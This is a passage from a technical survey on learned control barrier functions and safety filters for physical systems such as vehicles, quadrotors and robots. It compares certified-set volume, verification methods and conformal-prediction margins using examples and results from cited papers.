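The method also can't certify some valid sets. Its error term, which covers the states between corners, requires the system to be able to move strictly inward from every state on the set's edge. In the wall example, a vehicle on the edge of the maximal safe set can only brake fully, which moves its state along the edge until it stops, so the method can never certify the whole set. Dividing the state space into pieces also becomes difficult beyond about six dimensions, although newer algorithms have reached 17. A method that separates size from validity this cleanly may therefore be unavailable for systems like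 the 12-state quadrotor.

### Combining several valid certificates

Samanipour and Poonawala (2026), in *ReLU Barrier Functions for Nonlinear Systems with Constrained Control*, present a variant that does not measure volume. They compute certificates with linear programs, which require a fixed γ in the barrier condition. Because this condition also applies to uncertified states, the choice of γ affects the certified set. A larger γ lets h fall faster inside the set but requires it to rise faster outside, so no single value is best everywhere.

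Their earlier method tried several values and kept the largest set, which meant computing volumes, an expensive step in many dimensions. The new method keeps all the certificates and combines them:

h(x) = max{h₁(x), h₂(x), …, h_m(x)}.

A state is certified if it lies in the set of at least one individual certificate. A trajectory that starts in one of these sets stays in it under the chosen controller, so it also stays in their union. If two sets each cover 5 units and overlap in 4, their union covers 6. The union is never smaller than the largest single set, and forming it requires no weight.

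The linear programs use a simplified model of the system, so a separate check has to confirm the result for the real equations. If the check fails in some region, Samanipour and Poonawala increase the assumed model error there and solve again. In simulations of a pendulum and a cart-pole with limited inputs, their certified sets were larger than those from a single γ. The union contains only states that at least one certificate covers, so how much it adds depends on how different the certificates are.

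An upper bound on the maximal safe set would show how much a certified set could still grow. *Computing the Maximal Controlled Invariant Set for Neural Network Control Systems* (Ye, Zhang and Xu, 2026) approximates the maximal set from both inside and outside for systems whose model includes a neural network. If the inner approximation has 80% of the outer one's volume, no method can enlarge the inner one by more than a quarter.

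### Comparing volumes at equal safety

In the wall example, the certificate that assumes brakes twice as strong covers 7.33 units, against 6.67 for the correct formula, but the extra states are doomed. Accepting only states with h ≥ t can make this certificate safe. Excluding every doomed state in the window requires t = 1, which leaves 3.33 units, half of what the correct formula covers.

*ConDR* (2026) applies this kind of test to neural networks that estimate the set of doomed states. It adjusts each network's threshold until the share of doomed states wrongly accepted as safe meets the same target, then compares how much space each network marks as unsafe. On the Air3D test problem, the new training method marked less space as unsafe than DeepReach, an established method for learning reachable sets. Adjusting the thresholds cancels any advantage from overall caution, so the new method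 had placed the boundary better. On the larger Air6D problem, the volumes differed by at most 0.0003, which suggests little gain in placement.

Neither the factor of 54 for the hand-designed quadcopter formula nor the 14% for the quadrotor comes from comparing sets at equal safety. Liu and colleagues came closer in their weight experiment by matching the violation losses, but equal average losses can still come from different violations.

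### What volume misses

Even a valid increase in volume may not help with the task. The certificate that forbids all motion toward the wall covers 4 units, but under it a vehicle parked at p = 2 can never reach a goal at p = 1. A certificate that limits the speed to 0.5 in both directions and requires room to brake allows the trip but covers only 1.98 units, so it would score lower on a volume term.

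One remedy is to count only states that the system is likely to visit during the task. Luo and Ma aim to certify states near the trajectories of their current and past policies, so that the network does not waste capacity on regions with little reward. But a filter built this way may block a new task that requires visiting other states.

Volume also doesn't measure whether a set is connected. For example, a robot that controls its velocity in a safe corridor from 0 to 10 can stand still anywhere, so any part of the corridor is a valid certified set. Together, the intervals from 0 to 4 and from 6 to 10 cover 8 units, while the interval from 2 to 8 covers only 6. But a robot at 3 that has to reach 7 can get there only by using the smaller set, because the larger one has a gap between 4 and 6. Neither the sigmoid term nor the second stage of Strong and colleagues' method rewards joining the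 two pieces.

Finally, the result depends on the units used to describe the state. Measuring a position in centimeters instead of meters multiplies every volume by 100. This doesn't change which set is larger, but if the loss adds the raw volume with a fixed weight, it changes the balance between the volume term and the rest of the loss. The sigmoid is even more sensitive to the units of h. If h is a distance in meters, a state half a meter outside the set has h = −0.5 and a pull of 0.235. In centimeters, the same state has h = −50 and practically no pull.

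Changing the variable can even reverse which of two certificates is larger. Suppose speeds range from 0 to 20 meters per second, and one certificate covers 0 to 12 while another covers 10 to 20. Measured by speed, the first is larger, at 60% against 50%. Measured by kinetic energy, which grows with the square of speed, the first covers only 36% and the second covers 75%. The range chosen for each variable also affects training. Cao and colleagues spread their samples along each variable according to its range, so a designer who lists a wider range for the rotation rate shifts training toward fast rotations, even if the quadrotor never spins that fast.

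## What validity costs in usefulness

A larger certified set helps only if the system has a use for the extra states. In October 2025, Oh and colleagues proved that under ideal conditions, a controller that learns with a perfect safety filter, which changes only unsafe actions, can eventually do its task as well as the best safe controller. Engineers can rarely build such a filter, and how much a real one reduces performance depends on how it differs from a perfect one.

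### Why a perfect filter costs nothing

Oh and colleagues model the task as a Markov decision process. At each step the controller picks an action a in the current state s, receives a reward r(s, a) and moves to a random next state s⁺. A reward t steps ahead is multiplied by dᵗ, where the discount factor d lies between 0 and 1. They call a policy safe only if it avoids failure with probability 1.

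The theorem concerns two problems. In one, the learner must find the best policy among the safe ones. In the other, it may propose any action a in state s, and the system carries out φ(s, a), where φ is a perfect filter. The best expected reward is the same in both problems from every state in the maximal safe set. If training behind the filter comes within ε of the best possible reward, the learned policy and its filter together come within ε of the best safe policy.

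The proof rests on these assumptions:

- The maximal safe set is not empty, and every training episode starts in it.
- The rewards are bounded, and neither they nor the transition probabilities change over time.
- A perfect filter exists, and the system uses the same one in training and in operation.

Write Q(s, a) for the reward of action a plus the discounted value of what follows. The best value at s is then

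max over safe actions a of Q(s, a)

in the problem with safe policies only, and

max over all actions a of Q(s, φ(s, a))

in the filtered problem. A perfect filter can output every safe action and no unsafe one, so both maxima run over the same set. Discounting makes each update a contraction, so each problem has only one solution, and the solutions coincide.

Suppose a robot can turn left, which is unsafe, go straight, which is worth 3, or stop, which is worth 0. Proposing a left turn is worth 0 if the filter replaces it with stopping, and 3 if the filter replaces it with going straight. The robot can get 3 either way by proposing to go straight, so the choice of replacement doesn't affect the best value it can get. But if the filter also replaced going straight with stopping, the best value would be 0.

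The filtered problem is an ordinary Markov decision process, so algorithms that converge on such problems also converge here, provided they still explore enough. Oh and colleagues do not prove how fast they converge.

The theorem compares the filter only with other safe policies. If the quickest way to a goal runs through states where a crash is possible, every safe policy has to take longer. The theorem also doesn't cover unbounded disturbances. If Gaussian noise shifts a vehicle's position at every step, each action has a nonzero chance of putting the vehicle through a wall, so no state is safe with probability 1 and the maximal safe set is empty.

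The theorem's assumptions are also stronger than necessary. For a given starting state, a filter does not reduce the best achievable safe performance if it keeps the system safe and allows every action that the best safe policy takes from that state onward. A certificate with low coverage can therefore leave performance unchanged on one task and reduce it substantially on another.

### Tests with approximate filters

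Oh and colleagues tested the idea on a small simulated car in Safety Gymnasium, a collection of benchmark tasks. In the Goal task, the car drives to a target inside a square wall and must not touch four pillars. In the Circle task, it earns reward by driving fast along a circle inside the wall.

They first used reinforcement learning to train a fallback controller and a safety value function, and then built two filters from them. The value-based filter overrides an action when the learned value is too low. The rollout-based filter simulates the proposed action, followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback controller, and allows the action only if the car reaches a known safe state in that time. They compared both filters with two methods that had none. One was soft actor-critic (SAC), with episodes that end at the first violation. The other was constrained policy optimization (CPO), which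 limits the expected number of violations. Each method had five training runs with different random seeds:

| Method | Violations while learning the task | Final return on Goal | Final return on Circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout-based filter | None | Level with the value-based filter | Highest |
| Value-based filter | Some, but fewer than SAC or CPO | Level with the rollout-based filter | Level with SAC |
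| SAC | Most on Circle | No higher than with the filters | Level with the value-based filter |
| CPO | Most on Goal | Lower at first, level after longer training | Very low at first, level with SAC after longer training |

On Circle, learning was also fastest with the rollout-based filter. Oh and colleagues suggest that without filtering, the car would often hit the wall while exploring higher speeds, so blocking those attempts leaves more useful experience.

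The results show that a good approximate filter need not hurt performance, but these filters may still keep the return below that of the best safe policy, which nobody knows for either task. The comparison also leaves out the two million steps used to train the fallback controller, while the task policies had 100,000 on Goal and 150,000 on Circle. That extra training may be worthwhile because one filter can serve many tasks, but the zero in the table counts only violations during task training. Oh and colleagues tried several thresholds for the value-based filter and kept the one with the best return and fewest violations, which makes its result somewhat optimistic.

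The rollout-based filter had zero violations because the car can stop. Its known safe state is a speed below 0.01, from which a command of zero keeps the car still. The fallback controller was never trained to stop, but it had learned to slow down or turn on the spot near obstacles. The filter uses stopping only as a fallback, so the car can still drive fast. For an air taxi that can't stop, the designer would have to supply another known safe set, such as an obstacle-free circle to fly around.

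### When the certified set leaves out the best route

Suppose two safe routes lead to a goal with a reward of 1. One takes 3 steps and the other takes 8, but the certified set includes only the longer route. With a discount factor of 0.95, the routes are worth

0.95³ = 0.857 and 0.95⁸ = 0.663.

The filter blocks every action that leads onto the short route, so a controller using this filter can achieve a value of at most 0.663. More training brings the controller closer to that limit, but only changing the certificate or the filter can recover the missing 23%.

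The loss depends on the task as well as on the certified set. With a discount factor of 0.99, the short route is worth 0.970 and the long route 0.923, so leaving out the short route loses only 5%. If the set left out only the long route, there would be no loss. If it left out both, the controller would never earn the reward.

A similar loss may have occurred in an experiment by Wang, Knoedler and colleagues (2024), in *Simultaneous Synthesis and Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions*. They trained a controller to steer a point robot around an obstacle, with and without a neural CBF as a filter. The robot hit obstacles in some of the unfiltered training runs but in none of the filtered ones. The filtered controller earned more reward at the very beginning, but then improved more slowly and settled at a lower level. Wang and colleagues attribute the loss to a certified set that was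 smaller than it could have been.

That explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't separate it from other possible causes. A CBF filter also limits how fast h may fall inside the certified set, so it can slow the robot down even if the set is perfect. In addition, the filter enforced a speed limit while the reward penalized only collisions, so the unfiltered controller may have been free to drive faster.

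### What a verifier proves

Wang and colleagues verified their certificates for a simulated pendulum during training. Their verifier checks that h is negative at every state outside the constraint set and that, at every state inside it, some allowed input satisfies the barrier condition. Neither condition requires the safe set to have a minimum size.

The constant h = −1 would fail this test, because the barrier condition also covers uncertified states. But other functions with an empty certified set can pass. One is h = −e^(−2p), which keeps rising as the vehicle drives away from the wall, until the vehicle leaves the region that the verifier checks. Wang and colleagues train on a Hamilton–Jacobi equation, so their training loss would still penalize this function.

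An empty set satisfies the conditions in *SEEV* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2024) even more easily. They require the certified set to lie inside the constraint set, and they check the available inputs only on the certified set's edge, which an empty set doesn't have. *SEEV* avoids an empty set through its training loss, which penalizes the network for rejecting sampled initial states, and through its search for the edge, which begins on a line between an unsafe state and a certified initial one.

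### Exact verification and verification during training

Zhang and colleagues exactly verify ReLU networks, which divide the state space into pieces and are linear on each. The verifier finds one piece that the edge of the certified set crosses, then moves from neighbor to neighbor until it has found all the others. On each piece it tries a quick test that is sufficient for validity, and solves the full problem only if that test fails. If it finds a violation, the state where it occurs is added to the training data.

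The number of pieces determines how long this takes, so Zhang and colleagues add a training term that reduces the number of pieces along the edge. The table shows how much of the safe region the certificates covered with and without a strong version of this term. The last column multiplies the original coverage by the published ratio:

| System and network | Pieces on the edge, without the term | Coverage, without | Pieces, with the term | Coverage, with |
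|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle avoidance, 2 layers of 8 | 26 | 89.5% | 13 | 90.0% |
| Obstacle avoidance, 2 layers of 16 | 116 | 83.7% | 98 | 88.3% |
| Obstacle avoidance, 4 layers of 8 | 40 | 91.9% | 13 | 86.1% |
| Obstacle avoidance, 4 layers of 16 | 156 | 87.8% | 64 | 91.1% |
| Spacecraft, 4 layers of 8 | 6,371 | 98.6% | 627 | 98.6% |

For obstacle avoidance, networks simple enough for exact verification covered 84% to 92% of the same safe region. The extra training term that makes verification easier had no consistent effect on coverage, which rose by up to 5 points in some cases and fell by 6 in another. Verification mainly limited the size of the network. On the spacecraft, a network with two layers of 16 units was too complex to train to a fully verifiable certificate without the extra term. Smaller networks still covered 98.6% of the safe region there, but a system with a more complicated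 safe region may need the larger network.

Wang and colleagues instead use linear bounds on boxes of states, which also work for smooth networks. If a box still fails at the smallest allowed size, its center becomes new training data. On the pendulum, 200 rounds of training on fixed data gave a network that violated the barrier condition in some regions. Training with the verifier's feedback then produced a valid certificate after 240 rounds.

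These bounds are conservative, so the verifier can reject a valid certificate. A certificate needs some slack to pass, so Wang and colleagues train with a margin of 0.05 on the barrier condition. With γ = 0.5, a state where the best input can only hold h constant meets this margin only if h is at least 0.1. Near the edge, where h is close to zero, the system must be able to move inward. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the margin shrinks the certified set. An exact verifier doesn't need this slack in principle, although training may still need it to remove the last violations.

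The verified set for the pendulum was nonetheless close to the largest one computed on a grid. It was also larger than the set from an unverified neural CBF, which violated the barrier condition at about 13 of a million test points. Validity didn't reduce the set's size in that comparison, but the unverified method was at a disadvantage because it relied on safe labels, which covered only a disc filling 42% of the constraint set. Wang and colleagues compare the sets in a plot and give no volumes.

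### Margins from held-out errors

When exact verification takes too long, a designer can measure a certificate's errors on held-out data and subtract a safety margin from its values. Conformal prediction is a statistical method for choosing that margin. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai apply it to learned safety values in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025). For each calibration state, they compare the predicted value with the value that the learned safe controller achieves in simulation. The error is how much the prediction exceeds the achieved value, or zero if it doesn't.

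With n calibration errors and a permitted error rate a, the margin q is the k-th smallest error, where

k = (n + 1)(1 − a), rounded up.

For n = 99 and a = 0.05, k is 95, so the margin q is the 95th smallest calibration error, and at most four errors exceed it. The filter then lets the nominal controller act only if the predicted value of the next state is greater than q. If the new state comes from the same distribution as the calibration states, the probability that its error exceeds q is at most a. This method requires no assumptions about the network or the shape of the distribution.

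Subtracting q from h lowers the certificate everywhere, including where it was accurate. For the vehicle and the wall, the correct braking formula shows the price in the usual window:

| Margin subtracted from h | Safe states still certified |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 0.1 | 94% |
| 0.3 | 82% |
| 1 | 44% |
| 2 or more | 0% |

A few large errors in one difficult corner of the state space can therefore remove safe states far away from it.

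The margin can even be infinite. With 99 calibration samples and a permitted error rate of 0.005, k is 100 × 0.995 = 99.5, which rounds up to 100. There are only 99 errors, and a hundredth could be arbitrarily large, so the method has to set q to infinity. The guarantee still holds, but the certified set is empty, so the certificate is vacuous. In the filter of Tabbara and colleagues, the nominal controller would never act.

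A finite margin requires at least 1/a − 1 samples, where a is the permitted error rate. Here that is 199 samples, and with exactly 199 the margin equals the largest error observed. For a permitted error rate of one in a million, the minimum is 999,999 samples, however accurate the network is.

### What the margin guarantees

Even with 199 samples, the 0.005 rate is guaranteed only on average over the calibration sets that could have been drawn, so the rate for a particular set can be higher. When the margin is the largest of n calibration errors, the probability that more than a share ε of new states will have errors above it can be as high as (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.005 and n = 199, this is 37%. Reducing it to 5% takes 598 samples.

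In *CP-NCBF*, Tayal, Singh and colleagues (2025) build this second probability into their guarantee. They score each sampled state by its worst violation of three conditions: h ≥ 0 on a set of initial safe states, h < 0 on unsafe states, and the barrier condition everywhere. They prove that, with a chosen confidence, at least a share 1 − ε of all states scores at most the margin q. If q is zero or less, that share of states satisfies every condition. Otherwise, they retrain the network with a stricter target and calibrate again.

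The theorem covers a single calibration. If each calibration has up to a 5% chance of wrongly passing a bad certificate, a designer who makes up to five attempts and stops at the first success could have up to a 25% chance of accepting a bad one. A fresh final calibration after training ends would avoid this.

The guarantee also applies to a share of states rather than a share of trajectories. Suppose 0.1% of states violate a condition. If a trajectory of 1,000 steps visited states at random, it would have a 63% chance of meeting at least one violation. Real trajectories do not sample states at random, and a nominal controller that pushes toward danger will make the system spend more time near the edge, where violations matter most. Tayal and colleagues found in simulation that safety rates were close to the guaranteed share of states, but the theorem does not imply this.

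Allowing even a tiny share of violations makes it easier for a function with an empty safe set to pass the barrier condition. In the six-dimensional example, h = −|x|² − 0.01 certifies no state as safe, yet it violates the condition in only 0.000008% of the cube, far below a limit of 0.1%. Tayal and colleagues exclude such functions by also checking the certificate on the initial safe states. In their ground vehicle test, these states cover 44% of the positions, so a certificate that rejected them all could not pass.

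Tabbara and colleagues use a second calibration to address the difference between states and trajectories. Adding a margin affects when the fallback controller takes over and therefore which states the system visits, so the original calibration data may no longer be representative. They therefore run the finished filter from new starting states and record the lowest safety margin along each trajectory. The guarantee applies to new trajectories from the same distribution of starting states. It does not measure usefulness, since a filter that always keeps the vehicle parked would satisfy it.

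### How much the neural CBF methods give up

Tayal and colleagues compared certificates with guarantees of 99.5% and 99.9% on a simulated aerial vehicle with six state variables. The stricter guarantee gave a visibly smaller certified set, but they report no volumes. On a ground vehicle with three state variables, the 99.9% certificate covered more of the state space than a certificate from an older method, which proves validity at every state by dense sampling. The larger coverage reflects both better training and a weaker requirement, since the 99.9% guarantee allows exceptions. The older method could not handle the aerial vehicle because dense sampling became infeasible beyond five dimensions.

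Kim, Sharpless and colleagues (2025), in *Reachability Barrier Networks*, put numbers on the trade. They trained a certificate for three cars that must not collide, with nine state variables in total, and calibrated a margin on three million simulated starting states. They then tested the certificate in a CBF filter, with and without the margin. In the table, both kinds of error are shares of all tested states, unlike the false-safe and false-unsafe rates used elsewhere:

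| γ | Certified but crashed, no margin | Certified but crashed, with margin | Uncertified but safe, no margin | Uncertified but safe, with margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 6.8% |
| 0.5 | 1.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 12.0% |
| 1 | 2.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 16.0% |

The margin removed between seven and nine safe states from the certificate for every dangerous one. A larger γ makes the filter brake later and requires a larger margin.

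Kim and colleagues also ran the learned safe controller without a nominal controller. It never crashed from a certified state, even before they added the margin. Adding the margin therefore brought no visible benefit, and it raised the share of rejected safe states from 0.4% to between 7% and 11%. Whether a margin is worthwhile thus depends on the controller used with the certificate. Kim and colleagues had enough data, at three million samples, to use higher confidence levels than the 98.5% to 99.5% they chose, but they stayed in that range partly because a few outliers would have inflated the margin above it.

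With little data, the margin can pay off in safety. MS, Dsouza and Prakash (2025), in *CPED-NCBFs*, trained certificates from expert demonstrations and compared fixed margins with conformal ones on a simulated wheeled robot:

| Type of margin | Safe runs, 1,000 training samples | Safe runs, 5,000 samples | Safe runs, 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 90.5% | 98.1% | 99.7% |
| Conformal | 98.8% | 99.1% | 99.4% |

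At 1,000 samples the conformal margins were large, and MS and colleagues describe the resulting certificate as highly conservative. They don't report how much space it certified, so we can't tell how much was given up for the extra 8 points of safety. At 10,000 samples the difference in safety was only 0.3 points, which is too small to be meaningful in a test of 100 simulated trajectories.

The method uses a separate margin for each of the three conditions, so that a large error in one doesn't tighten the others. But the permitted error rate then has to be split three ways, so for a total of 0.005, each condition needs at least 599 samples instead of 199. The stated confidence of 95% is also too high. If each margin can fail with a probability of 5%, all three are only guaranteed to hold together with 85% confidence.

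### When safety has to cost performance

The theorem of Oh and colleagues, which seems to show that safety need not reduce performance, is compatible with the losses measured by Kim and colleagues, which seem to show that every real filter has to give up some performance. The theorem assumes that the filter has the exact maximal safe set. When a filter uses a learned set instead, how far that set differs from the maximal one is unknown, and the conformal margin that accounts for this uncertainty reduces performance.

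For some systems, the ideal filter is within reach. Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues (2025), in *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions*, treat linear systems with convex constraints, for which established tools can compute a set that some allowed control keeps invariant. They turn this set directly into a barrier function, without shrinking it, and their definition of a CBF requires the certified set to be nonempty. One setting s, between 0 and 1, controls the filter through

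h(x⁺) ≥ (1 − s)h(x).

With s = 1, the filter intervenes only when the next state would leave the set. If the set is also the maximal safe set, the filter is perfect and the theorem applies.

Wabersich and colleagues nevertheless recommend smaller values of s for systems with noisy measurements or slow actuators. Suppose the certified set runs from −1 to 1, h = 1 − |x|, and the system is at x = 0.5. With s = 1 it may move as far as 1 in one step, but with s = 0.1 it may move only as far as 0.55. Intervening this early reduces performance but leaves a margin for sensor errors that the model doesn't include.

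A filter can also improve performance, if accidents are expensive enough. Kim and colleagues let three small robots drive to a series of goals, with and without a filter. After a collision, the robots had to stop and turn away from each other:

| Controller | Goals reached per minute | Collisions per minute |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 20.8 | 7.4 |
| Filter, γ = 0 | 12.6 | 0.2 |
| Filter, γ = 0.5 | 29.2 | 0.4 |
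| Filter, γ = 1 | 30.6 | 1.8 |

The most cautious filter cut the number of goals by 39%, while the other two raised it by at least 40%. Each setting ran for only five minutes, so the collision rates are rough estimates, but the difference in goals is large. The robots had a separate routine to free them when they blocked each other, and the filters might have done worse without it.

Uncertainty also reduces usefulness, and part of that loss would remain even with perfect computation. Suppose the vehicle's brakes work at anywhere from half to full strength, depending on the weather. A safe controller must be able to stop with the weakest brakes, so the maximal safe set covers 5.89 units of the window instead of 6.67. A perfect filter for that set is no more restrictive than the best safe controller, because no safe controller could use the other 0.78 units.

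If the brakes always work at full strength but the designer doesn't know this and plans for half, the certificate is the same. It again leaves out 0.78 units, but this time a controller designed with better information could have used them. A few braking tests would recover the loss, but more training behind the same filter would not.
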